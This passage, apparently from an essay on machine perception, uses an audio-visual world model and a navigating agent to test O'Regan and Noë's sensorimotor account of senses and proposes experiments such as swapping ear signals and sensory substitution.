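The negative verdict is hardest to defend for a system whose picture and sound both change lawfully when it moves. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Visual World Models*, built a model that learns

P(*v′*, *h′* | *v*, *h*, *a*),

where *v* is the recent pictures, *h* is the recent sound at two ears, *a* is a movement, and *v′* and *h′* are what follows. It learned from 30 hours of recordings in 76 simulated indoor scenes, each with a ringing phone tone at a fixed place. An agent moved forward 15 centimetres or turned 10 degrees at a time. Data of this kind are scarce, as *BinauralVAE* (2026) notes, and Zerkowski and Velho (2026), in *AudioWorldSim*, offer a simulator to produce more.

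The model's predictions of the difference in sound level between the ears were off by 2.5 decibels on average, equivalent to making one ear's signal a third too strong relative to the other's. A video-and-sound generator adapted to take movements as input was off by 3.0 decibels. When Wang and colleagues then let an agent use the model to compare possible movements on its way to the sound, the average number of actions fell from 333 to 317. Perfect predictions would have reduced it to 298.

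The predictor alone has no more claim to senses than other world models, because something else supplies its movements. The agent that uses it to navigate has a much better claim. When the agent turns, the picture shifts and the balance of sound between its ears changes. If it turns its back on the phone, the phone leaves the picture but remains audible. By O'Regan and Noë's criterion, an agent that has mastered the laws of how both picture and sound change as it moves has two senses, although it has no eyelids and cannot turn its camera without turning its ears.

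A critic could reply that the model learns one law for a combined list of pixels and sound values, and that only the engineers divide the list in two. The model's design does not settle this. Wang and colleagues gave each kind of input its own sub-networks within a shared transformer, but removing these raised the error in level only from 2.5 to 2.7 decibels.

Researchers would first have to measure whether the system has learned the laws that set hearing apart from the other senses. Wang and colleagues measured the level difference between the ears but not the delay. Turning 10 degrees away from the source changes the delay by about 0.1 milliseconds, or fewer than two samples of their audio, so the test would need recordings with a higher sampling rate. It would also need sounds of many pitches, because a model that has learned only one ringtone could keep its pitch constant during an approach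 without having learned that approaching any sound barely changes its pitch. Researchers could run the same tests on Genie 4, which also produces sound.

They would then have to find out whether one of the agent's two skills can change without the other changing. Swapping the signals from its left and right ears should send it the wrong way when it heads for a phone behind a wall, but it should still steer well around furniture in view. If practice corrected its steering by sound while its steering by sight stayed the same throughout, the division would be in the agent's skills and not just in the engineers' file formats.

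In a machine version of sensory substitution, researchers could turn the camera's picture into a pattern of sound, send it through the audio encoder and let the agent practise. If the agent came to expect the pattern to expand as it approached an object, and used the pattern to steer around furniture, the sensorimotor criterion would count this as a form of seeing, while a criterion based on encoders would still count it as hearing.
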